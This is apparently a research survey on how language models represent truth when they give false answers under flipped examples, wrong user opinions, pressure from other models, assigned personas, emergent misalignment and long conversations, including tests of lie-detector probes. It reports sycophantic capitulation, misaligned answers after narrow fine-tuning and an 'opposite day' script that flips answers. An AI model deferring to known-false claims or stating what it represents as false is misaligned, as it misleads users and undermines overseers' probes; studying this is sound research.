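Off-by-one addition can separate two of the explanations, copying a label and doing a new task. If the new sum is 4 + 4, the answer that fits the pattern is 9. When 9 appears nowhere in the examples, a model that gives this answer must have picked up a rule, because it has no 9 to copy. The distinction is less clear with film reviews. A head that finds earlier favourable reviews and copies their label is in effect applying the new labelling, so the two explanations may describe the same computation.

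Some evidence suggests that models use separate attention heads to copy patterns from the prompt and to encode the task that the examples demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the top induction heads, which do the copying, with the top function vector heads, which encode the task, in 12 models. Seven models had no overlap between the two sets, and the others had 5% to 15%. The function vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers.

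To test whether GPT-J treats the permuted labels as a mere relabelling, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy again rose and then fell across the layers, but stopping early no longer gave better than chance accuracy, as it had with the original words. They conclude that the real meanings of the labels matter. This rules out a model that treats "positive" as an arbitrary symbol from the start, but not one whose middle layers use the ordinary meaning and whose later layers apply the new one, which would also look like an override.

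Whether a model can adopt a reversed labelling depends on its size and training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in six two-class tasks, with 16 examples per class. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 100%, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model reversed most of its answers. Smaller models mostly stayed at or above chance. With the labels "foo" and "bar", which have no ordinary meaning to override, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which lost little.

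Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels but worse at following flipped labels. The base models' accuracy fell as low as 31% when every label was flipped, while the tuned versions' accuracy never fell clearly below chance. Results from base models like GPT-J may therefore overstate how readily a chat model follows a few flipped examples.

Two studies of open models also found that flipped labels are hard to learn. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels than with the default ones. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. With a few flipped examples, the models followed the prompt more often only by becoming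 less accurate, and none learned to reverse the labels consistently, so the examples seem to have confused the models more than taught them a new task.

The number of examples may explain why some models flip and others don't. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each example as evidence for one interpretation of the prompt over another. Let $c$ be the interpretation that the labels are flipped. After $N$ flipped examples, the log odds of $c$ are

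$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The starting value $b$ is negative when flipped labels seem unlikely in advance, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. With $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for instance, the probability of the flipped interpretation is 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 98% after 64. A model could therefore appear to ignore flipped labels in a short prompt and follow them in a longer one.

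Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B, mainly with examples that evoke a character. They also tried flipped sentiment labels for financial news, and the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. The model needed many more examples to flip labels than to adopt a character, which could explain why Krishna Kumar found no flips in models of similar size with short prompts.

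"Belief" in this account means a belief about which task the prompt sets. A model could assign 98% probability to the labels being flipped and still represent the last review as favourable. It would need to represent it that way to answer "negative" correctly with flipped labels. The account therefore fits a separate answer variable better than a changed belief about the review, though Bigelow and colleagues didn't test whether the original assessment survives.

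### A wrong opinion from the user

A user's opinion gives the model one wrong answer to one question, with no pattern to infer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added wrong opinions, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. Seven models of about 7 billion parameters agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The user's claimed expertise made little difference, but agreement was 13.6% higher on average when the opinion was in the first person ("I believe") than in the third ("they believe").

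Wang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 1 to 10, the model favoured neither the right answer nor the user's. The results for the plain and opinion prompts diverged around layers 16 to 19. There, the model developed a preference for the right answer with the plain prompt, but when the prompt included the user's opinion, its preference for the user's answer grew and the right answer never gained a strong lead. "Overridden" may therefore be the wrong word, at least for the answer that the logit lens can read, because the right answer wasn't established first.

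They also patched activations between the two prompts. When they replaced the opinion run's activation with the plain run's, agreement fell by 36% in Llama, and the reverse swap produced agreement in plain runs. But they patched layer 32, the last layer, just before the activation is turned into a word. Changing it there almost amounts to changing the answer directly, so the test is weak evidence of where the opinion takes effect.

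Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used a better test. They kept only science questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly and wrongly after a user gave a wrong opinion. Their control left out the opinion and swapped the letters of two options, so that the right answer moved, for example, from D to B. Adding the opinion and swapping the letters both make the model answer B. If a layer matters only in the opinion run, it is probably processing the opinion and not just selecting a letter.

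At each layer, they copied the last token's vector from the plain run into one of the other runs. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the changed answer. The share of the original answer that the patch restores is

$$\bar\Delta(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 4 in the plain run, $-2$ in the opinion run and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the letter-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17, while patching the opinion run began to have an effect around layer 12. The logit lens showed no preference between the answers until after layer 16, so the opinion was influencing the last token several layers before the lens could detect it.

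This also matters for interpreting the critical layer that Halawi and colleagues located with the logit lens. If false demonstrations work in the same way, they could start to influence the model some layers before the decoded accuracies diverge.

Chen and colleagues traced the early effect to a small set of attention heads, which they call opinion heads. Probes on these heads' outputs could identify the user's answer but mostly not the right one. Later heads that retrieve the answer encoded the right answer in plain runs and the user's answer in opinion runs. The model therefore seems to retrieve the wrong answer, rather than retrieve the right one and then replace it. Removing a few opinion heads eliminated most of the agreement in Llama and hardly affected accuracy on plain questions, so the model still had what it needed to answer correctly. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was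 spread over more heads.

Opinion heads do more than copy letters. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without naming it. The overlap was also eight of ten for questions with no options and for opinions given after the model had answered. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were the same. Several of the other heads encoded the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This case fits the idea of an override better, because the model had the right answer available and moved away from it.

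Deference may also differ by subject and by model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement on facts with agreement on opinions and found that Gemma-3-12B represents the two in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B does.

### Wrong answers from several other models

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, replaced the user's opinion with arguments from three other models that all supported the same wrong answer. They used 400 humanities questions to which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally gave the right answer with a probability above 0.8. At each layer, they trained a four-way probe on runs without the arguments to predict the letter of the right answer, then applied it unchanged to runs with them. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

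| Source of the wrong answer | Model switched to a wrong answer | Frozen probe accuracy, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| User's assertion | 44% | 35.5% |
| Three models, quoted by the user | 76% | 18.75% |
| Three models, shown as the model's own earlier replies | 98% | 1.5% |

Kumarappan and Mujoo interpret accuracy below 25% as a sign that pressure replaces the right answer instead of just weakening it. But the probe may be following the model's answer instead of the truth, as an honest-only probe may when it inverts under a lie instruction. In all three rows, its accuracy is no higher than the share of questions the model still answered correctly.

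Patching showed that the change happens between layers 14 and 18. Copying in the plain run's vector at layer 12 had no effect, but copying it at any layer from 18 onward restored almost all of the lost probability. Attention carried the effect, and the feed-forward blocks contributed nothing measurable. Later interventions were much less successful at restoring the right answer. At layer 19, the researchers took 100 features that had changed under pressure and reset them to their normal values. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 21.9 points, but that of the right answer rose by only 3.5, and the rest went to the other two wrong options. If the right answer had still been represented intact, we would expect its probability to rise more.

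Having one of the three models argue for the right answer had a much larger effect, reducing the share of wrong answers from 76% to 5%. Training a model to be agreeable doesn't seem to cause the problem, since base models gave in at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

These experiments on Llama-3.1-8B roughly agree about the layers involved, even though the prompts differ.

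| Layers (of 32) | What happens | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 12 | The user's opinion begins to affect the last token | Patching | Chen and colleagues |
| 14–18 | Pressure from other models changes the answer | Patching | Kumarappan and Mujoo |
| 16–19 | Plain and opinion prompts diverge | Logit lens | Wang and colleagues |
| From 17 | The model retrieves the answer it will give | Logit lens and patching | Chen and colleagues |

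### Whether the error still registers

The logit-lens results don't show whether a model that agrees with a false opinion still represents it as false. Pandey provides more direct evidence, from heads whose output differs between true and false statements and also between right and wrong opinions. Setting these heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. Removing Chen and colleagues' opinion heads lowered agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness because Pandey found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones. If so, the model would have one signal for what the user thinks and another for whether it is wrong.

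In a Gemma model, probes built from the shared signal transferred between factual statements and user opinions with an AUROC of 0.83. This transfer is better evidence than a decoded answer that a truth signal survives. A wrong opinion could still weaken the signal in the cases where the model agrees with it, and an average over all cases might not show this.

Few researchers have repeated the experiment with false demonstrations on recent models. The work on user opinions is newer, but its layer-by-layer results come mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pandey's logit-lens analysis of three models is a reason for caution about larger ones. The excess signal in the middle layers, which would indicate a later override, shrank from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to zero in Llama-3.1-70B. That analysis didn't use false demonstrations, so it doesn't directly test the critical layer. But a large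 model may combine the prompt's influence with its own knowledge before any answer is readable, and then the logit lens would show no right answer in the middle layers.

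## Assigned roles and personas: what the character says and what the model represents as true

Assigning a model a role can also lead it to make false statements, even if the prompt contains no instruction to lie and no false examples. A model told that it is Charles Darwin in 1882 may say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, which physicists no longer believe exists. The statement is false but fits the character. Unlike an instruction to lie, the role also calls for some true answers, since Darwin was right about natural selection.

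A model told to play Darwin could still represent the claim that the aether exists as false, or its truth signal could shift to match Darwin's beliefs. Most of the evidence suggests that a model given a role in its prompt still represents the same claims as true. Training that changes the model's weights can shift the truth signal further, though the size of the shift depends heavily on how it is measured.

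### Truthfulness as a trait of the speaker

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of why roles might matter. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, they proposed that models learn truthfulness as a trait of speakers. Online sources that are reliable on different subjects may share features such as a formal style. A model can predict their text better if it groups them into a "truthful persona" and infers from the context whether the current speaker fits it.

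Joshi and colleagues first tested whether the model makes this inference before it answers. They gave Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, questions that invite popular misconceptions, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of each question. The probe predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) of about 65% at layer 17, which was better than chance. They suspect the probe picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it, as in "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?"

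Fine-tuning gave stronger results. After training on truthful answers to some of the questions, Alpaca answered 74% of unrelated questions truthfully, up from 39%. Training on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help. But on a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training made no clear difference (54% before and 59% after, with margins of error of about 10 points), so part of the improvement may be specific to the original question set.

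Finally, they trained a small transformer on equations written by made-up agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 for a truthful agent and 1 for an untruthful one. When some agents were truthful about nearly every operator, the model predicted true answers for another agent with a good record, even on an operator it had never seen that agent use. This no longer happened when different agents were truthful about different operators. The model then predicted false answers even for the most reliable agent, because that agent most resembled one who was wrong about the operator.

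On this hypothesis, a role instruction should change which kind of speaker the model represents, and its answers should change to match. The prediction for truth probes is less clear. If a probe tracks the speaker's reliability, an unreliable role should lower the scores of all statements, including true ones. If it tracks what the current speaker believes, only statements the character believes should score higher. If it tracks what reliable speakers say, regardless of who is speaking now, the character's mistaken claims should still score as false.

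### Two kinds of falsehood

Separating these possibilities requires statements that are equally false but differ in whether the character would accept them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote such statements for 15 historical personas, ten of them real people and five general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each persona had 120 statements of each kind. For Darwin, Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples:

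| | Darwin would endorse it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light (era-believed) | The Sun orbits the Earth (era-false) |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection (era-true) | The continents drift across the Earth (era-disbelieved) |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood in the top row. A probe that tracks only modern truth should give both low scores, before and after the model takes on the role. Adding a long prompt may shift every score, as Schouten and colleagues found even with random letters, but a uniform shift cancels when one kind of falsehood is subtracted from the other. Writing $s$ for the average probe score, $EB$ for era-believed and $EF$ for era-false statements, the "protection gap" is

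$$\big[s_{\text{role}}(EB) - s_{\text{neutral}}(EB)\big] - \big[s_{\text{role}}(EF) - s_{\text{neutral}}(EF)\big].$$

Suppose a prompt lowers every score by 1 and Darwin's endorsement adds 0.4. The score for the aether then falls by 0.6 and the score for the orbiting Sun falls by 1, a difference of 0.4.

Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B characters in four ways. The first was a system prompt describing the person, the period and the limits of their knowledge. The second was a series of up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life that never gave the person's name. The third was fine-tuning on 300 replies written in character. The fourth and most intensive, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of a character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer replies that fit the description, then trains it on self-descriptions in the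 character's voice.

They compared these with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave much more broadly. After training on bad medical advice, Llama gave misaligned answers to unrelated open-ended questions 6% of the time, up from 0%.

The models adopted the characters, though not consistently with every method. Llama identified itself as the character in 100% of its replies with the system prompt and 98% after fine-tuning. With 32 biographical examples, the average was 50%, because Llama usually recognised famous people but often missed obscure ones. The results for that method therefore include many cases where the model never took on the role.

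### What training a character changes

To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the probe scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. To test whether a model would defend a claim, they wrote the claim into the model's reply and had a user object that many experts disagree. In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim. They adapted both tests from earlier work on implanted facts.

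| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rescaled probe result | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character replies | +0.05 (rise in era-believed statements) | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 (protection gap) | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 (rise in falsehoods about atrocities) | 56% | 82% |

The three probe results aren't directly comparable, because the middle one, +0.124, is the difference between era-believed and era-false statements, while the others are direct increases. It therefore can't show that Open Character Training moved beliefs about half as far as emergent misalignment did. Layer 56, with probes refitted to each model, allows a fairer comparison between Open Character Training and ordinary fine-tuning. The protection gap there was +0.201 after Open Character Training and close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning,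 so Open Character Training does seem to have a deeper effect.

The +0.124 also comes from layer 30. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain text and applied them to statements in a chat format. When they tested this transfer on ordinary true and false statements in Llama, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Results from layer 56 therefore deserve more weight.

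The fine-tuned Darwin usually backed down when challenged. In one conversation, he withdrew his claim about the aether while staying in character, explaining that he was no physicist. This alone is weak evidence, since the system prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. But when challenged on other claims, the same fine-tuned models defended 65% of era-true statements, 14% of era-believed ones and 0.5% of era-false ones. Modesty can't explain why they gave up false beliefs so much more readily than true ones, so modern truth still affected their replies.

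The results for emergent misalignment are harder to interpret. The misaligned Llama defended false claims in every category, including ordinary facts where the probe scores had hardly moved (+0.01). Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their test partly measures general rigidity, but rigidity alone doesn't explain why the model defended 56% of the false claims and only 35% of the true ones.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between the misaligned models and the fine-tuned characters either. When Llama models of both kinds were trained on 7,049 examples with the same settings, the Ada Lovelace model defended 3% of its false claims and the misaligned model defended 46%. The probe scores rose by 0.17 for the Lovelace model and 0.44 for the misaligned one. With 4,000 examples, the Lovelace model's score fell by 0.03, so the smaller increases may be mostly noise.

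### How a large protection gap can go with little movement toward truth

Every method of assigning a character produced a protection gap in Llama. At layer 56, the gap was +0.46 with biographical examples, +0.56 after Open Character Training, +0.86 with a system prompt and +0.93 after fine-tuning. These figures look much larger than the +0.05 in the table above because they are in raw probe units (log odds), while the table gives fractions of the distance from false to true. At layer 30, after rescaling, the gap from fine-tuning was only +0.08.

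The gap also doesn't require any statement to move toward truth. At layer 30, the raw scores of all the statements below fell when the model took on a role:

| Statements | System prompt | Fine-tuning | 32 biographical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | −0.91 | −0.07 | −0.50 |
| Era-false | −1.88 | −1.67 | −1.38 |
| Era-true | −1.61 | −1.00 | −1.84 |

With the system prompt, the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs, such as the aether, fell by 0.91, while its scores for other falsehoods fell by 1.88, a gap of 0.97. Scores for true statements also fell more than those for the character's beliefs, so the distance between the two shrank by 0.70. A probe with a fixed cut-off would still classify the aether as false, but it could become less reliable at ranking true statements above the character's mistakes. The exact figures are uncertain because the probe is weak at this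 layer.

One reading of the persona hypothesis predicts a general fall, because the probe would be tracking the speaker's reliability. The added text could equally explain the fall. The protection gap suggests that the character's beliefs have some further effect, but the control conditions make that effect look less specific to the character. In Llama at layer 30, the gap was +0.88 with biographical facts about the right person, +0.67 with facts about other historical people and about +0.35 with encyclopedia facts, so most of the effect appeared even when the examples described the wrong people. In Qwen, only the matching biographies gave a positive gap, which is better evidence for an effect of the particular character.

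If the model had fully adopted Darwin's worldview, it should also have begun to represent continental drift as false. With prompts, biographical examples and ordinary fine-tuning, probe scores for truths disbelieved in the character's era did not fall significantly further than scores for truths the character would accept. After Open Character Training, they fell further by 0.146 on the rescaled measure, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. But the fall appeared only with refitted probes, and the two groups of true statements didn't cover the same topics.

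### What the cosines between truth directions compare

Sturgeon and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training turned the truth direction. They trained a new probe on each altered Llama model and compared it with the original model's probe.

| Training | Layer | Cosine with the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character replies | 30 | about 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning on in-character replies | 56 | 0.82 |
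| Emergent misalignment | 56 | 0.58 |
| Open Character Training | 56 | 0.40 |

The reported contrast between the near-perfect stability of fine-tuned characters (cosine 0.97) and the rotation under emergent misalignment (0.58) compares figures from different layers. At the same layer, the figures are 0.82 and 0.58. Open Character Training rotated the direction most, although misaligned models showed the larger rise in probe scores. The amount of rotation is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's beliefs changed. The figures are also ordinary cosines, not covariance-weighted ones, so they may exaggerate the rotation.

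Frozen probes are more informative here. When Sturgeon and colleagues applied the original model's probe to the misaligned Llama, scores for denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.48, compared with 0.29 for the refitted probe. The activations had moved along the original truth direction, so a rotation alone can't explain the result.

For Open Character Training, the protection gap at layer 56 was +0.04 with the original probe and scale, +0.201 with a refitted probe, and +0.39 with the original direction but a scale recalculated for the trained model. Sturgeon and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that the beliefs did shift and that the old scale had hidden it. However, era-believed and era-false statements started out with nearly equal scores, so the tenfold increase from rescaling suggests that true and false statements were only about a tenth as far apart along the original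 direction in the trained model. The +0.39 may therefore be large because a small shift was divided by a small distance.

None of these cosines describes a prompted role. Because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, Sturgeon and colleagues used the original probe for system prompts and biographical examples without refitting it. But lie instructions and even added questions can turn the truth direction without changing the weights, so role instructions might too. The experiment can't show whether the model's representation of truth stayed the same or its truth direction turned in a way that the original probe partly missed.

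### A separate signal for what the character would endorse

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the truth probe was simply reading what the character would say, which would make the protection gap less interesting. They trained another probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. Two random directions in the same space would typically have a cosine of about 0.023 in magnitude, so the two probes' directions are no more aligned than expected by chance.

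In the two-component model, this would put endorsement on its own axis, much like an answer variable. The language model could represent the claim that the aether exists as false and also as something Darwin would accept, then use the second signal to choose its reply. This account fits the results for prompted roles well.

The evidence for such a variable is weaker than the probe's accuracy suggests. Both sets of statements are false, so there is no particular reason to expect a direction that separates them to track truth. The instructions for era-believed statements asked for superseded theories and common misconceptions, while those for era-false statements also asked for invented historical events. A probe could therefore distinguish once-respectable theories from fabrications even if the model doesn't represent what any character thinks. A better test would keep the statement about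 the aether the same and change the speaker from Darwin to a modern physicist. If the signal represents endorsement, it should change with the speaker. To show that the model uses this signal, researchers would also have to steer along that direction and see whether Darwin's answers change.

Plausibility is a problem for the truth probe, too. Fine-tuning raised the score of era-believed statements by only 0.05 on the scale from false to true, from about 0.38 to 0.43. They may have started that high because they sound like things people say. A probe that partly tracks how likely a statement is to appear in text would also respond to a Victorian character, because such a character is more likely to talk about the aether.

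### When the character gives the answer

Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn, so the model playing Darwin was reading a claim about the aether rather than making one. They report that putting the statements in the model's own turn didn't significantly change the results, but the model hadn't generated those statements either.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using answers that models wrote in character. Their 15 personas included a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each of 1,486 questions, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models gave one answer as the persona and one as the ordinary assistant. The researchers kept only questions where the assistant was right and the persona contradicted it.

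Every false answer in this set followed a persona prompt and every true one followed an assistant prompt, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting the prompt. Most existing probes separated the answers well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 in Llama. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same persona prompt, several probes did much worse. One that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it now tended to rank the persona's falsehoods above the truth.

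A new probe stayed at 0.976. Its training data included questions where the prompt called for the wrong answer but the label still followed the truth. A linear probe can therefore separate true from false answers in the activations under a persona prompt. However, the two answers also differ in voice. The assistant cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus" for the Moon landing, while the conspiracy theorist insists that the government obviously faked it. The probe was trained on plain facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, so it probably didn't learn to recognise these voices, but the test can't rule out that they helped.

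Another of their tests separates a character's belief from the required answer. The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13 but that the reply may agree or disagree with her. Except for one probe whose readings were reversed throughout, the existing probes still ranked 42 above 13, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 1. Their AUROCs fell to between 0.03 and 0.39 when the prompt required a certain kind of bracket and only the wrong answer used it, even though no character was involved. In Llama, then, the prompt's requirements inverted these probes much more readily than a character's false belief did.

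A prompt that states a false fact may affect a model differently from one that only describes a character. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that after a prompt implanted a false fact, standard truth probes tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false. The system prompt for Darwin gives his period, style and areas of knowledge but does not mention the aether. The model must infer his mistakes from its information about Victorian science, which may be easier if it still represents them as mistakes.

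### How a model represents the role itself

A model also has to keep track of which character it is playing. To find this information, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over replies to the same 240 questions. This gave each role up to two vectors, one from replies that fully adopted the role and one from replies that only partly did. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions explained 70% of the variation among these vectors.

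The direction of greatest variation ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The ordinary assistant lay near the reviewer end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the assistant's average activation minus the average for fully adopted roles. Steering models away from the assistant made them more likely to fully adopt a role and stop describing themselves as AI. The main directions were nearly the same in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which suggests that models learn to distinguish kinds of speaker before assistant training.

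That supports the premise of the persona hypothesis but provides little evidence about truth, because the roles differ in tone and vocabulary as well as in reliability, and Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the position on the axis changes how a truth probe reads a fact.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that assigned personas keep many of the assistant's internal features in a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. The study used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active when the model spoke as itself, as one of four personas (including a janitor and a dog) and as the writer of a story. At layer 17, the assistant shared 44 features with the personas but only 7 with the stories. The personas became less similar to the assistant in later layers. If the shared features include those used to access facts, this could explain why the model still represents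 Darwin's mistakes as false. However, the experiment used emotional conversations and didn't measure knowledge.

Behaviour in role-playing games also suggests that a role doesn't remove what the model knows. In one scene from Zhang (2026), *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, a character overhears two mechanics say in Spanish, a language he doesn't speak, that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. When he is asked what they said, the model playing him mentions the mirror and the warehouse. Zhang ran each scene in two versions with different hidden facts, to measure how often a model would mention the right one by guessing. Across 11 open models, characters used information from speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often.

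When asked out of character, most of the models could correctly say what the character had understood. They had both the hidden fact and the limits of the character's knowledge available, but didn't reliably combine them in character. Five of the six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, so it is avoidable in role-play. The hidden facts were in the prompt, which makes them easier to leak than something a model learned in training.

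### Whether misaligned training replaces a belief

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a prompt or light fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. A more recent experiment complicates the claim about emergent misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on one false fact each, with no harmful content, and measured how strongly a truth probe still favoured the true version. Models became more misaligned when more of the original belief survived. The correlation across facts was 0.96, with the Pluto fact as the one exception.

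Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also varied how they produced the training answers. For one set, they told the model to assert the false fact without admitting that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the fact was true. They removed these instructions before training. Compared with the first set, the answers from the imagined world left the model with a weaker belief in the truth and made it less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers suggest that the misalignment comes from stating things that the model still represents as false.

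The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they measure different beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues trained on bad medical advice and found the largest shifts in statements about historical atrocities. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief in the fact they had trained on. A model might keep representing the bad advice as false but start acting like a speaker who says false and harmful things, and then score other claims typical of that speaker as more true. That would fit the persona hypothesis quite well. Testing it would require measuring both kinds of belief in the same model.

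The shift may also be less permanent than "worldview" implies. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples at first seemed enough to erase the misalignment, and that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected whether it appeared. The paper questions whether emergent misalignment reflects a stable change in the model's representations.

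## Conversations that reverse what the model represents as factual

A conversation can lead a model into a role even if no prompt assigns one. For example, a model may start to describe itself as conscious after a long exchange about its inner life. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested truth probes on such exchanges. A probe that worked at the start of a conversation ranked false answers about the conversation's topic above true ones by the end, though it still mostly worked on unrelated facts. Prompted personas had much less effect in experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, but the two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

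### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two kinds of yes-no question. Generic questions cover basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Topic questions relate to a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). A language model wrote the questions, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. "Yes" is therefore right as often as "No", so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word.

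The researchers put each question in the user's turn, filled in the model's reply with "Yes" or "No", and recorded the activations at that answer token for each version. By then the model has processed the question and a specific answer, so a probe can score a false answer that the model would never have given. They trained a logistic regression probe on 90% of the generic questions and held back the rest for testing. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B.

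To summarise the results, they used a margin score,

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score before it becomes a probability, $a_i^+$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the false one. The table shows made-up scores for two questions.

| Question | True answer, before | False answer, before | True answer, after | False answer, after |
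|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through the vacuum of space? (No) | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Are you a large language model? (Yes) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The margin is $3 + 2 = 5$ before the conversation and $-4 + 1 = -3$ after it. It becomes negative even though the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly, so a negative margin doesn't mean every question has reversed. Like the AUROC, the margin doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount.

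### Opposite day

The simplest test was a three-turn script that combined a lie instruction with false examples, where a turn is one user message and one reply. In the first turn, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model plays along by denying that it is opposite day. In the next two turns, the model places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica and claims that the Earth is larger than the sun.

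Gemma's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 11.8% on general facts and from 90.0% to 26.7% on questions about its identity. Before the script, a probe trained only on questions with no preceding conversation separated true from false answers well. It did much worse after the first turn, and after the examples it tended to rate false answers as truer than true ones. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise.

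Honest-only probes often show this inversion under lie instructions. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which behaviour is correct in the current context instead of what is true. For the remaining experiments, they therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and kept truth as the label. The resulting mixed-context probe can't rely on the answer signal.

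If a conversation reverses this probe too, the answer signal from opposite day can't fully explain the reversal. The conversation may have changed what the model represents as true about the topic, or it may affect the probe through some other signal that opposite day doesn't change.

The second possibility is hard to exclude because a probe can evidently resist several known confounds and still be reversed by another. Von Klinski and colleagues report an example in Gemma 4 31B. One existing probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on each of three tests that set truth against likelihood, a character's belief or a required format. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when it had to rank true answers above a character's false ones after the same persona prompt, which means it usually ranked the false answers higher.

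### Two conversations and their effects

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation with another model about that model's consciousness. The other was a role-play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma's own answers, not of the probe.

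| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

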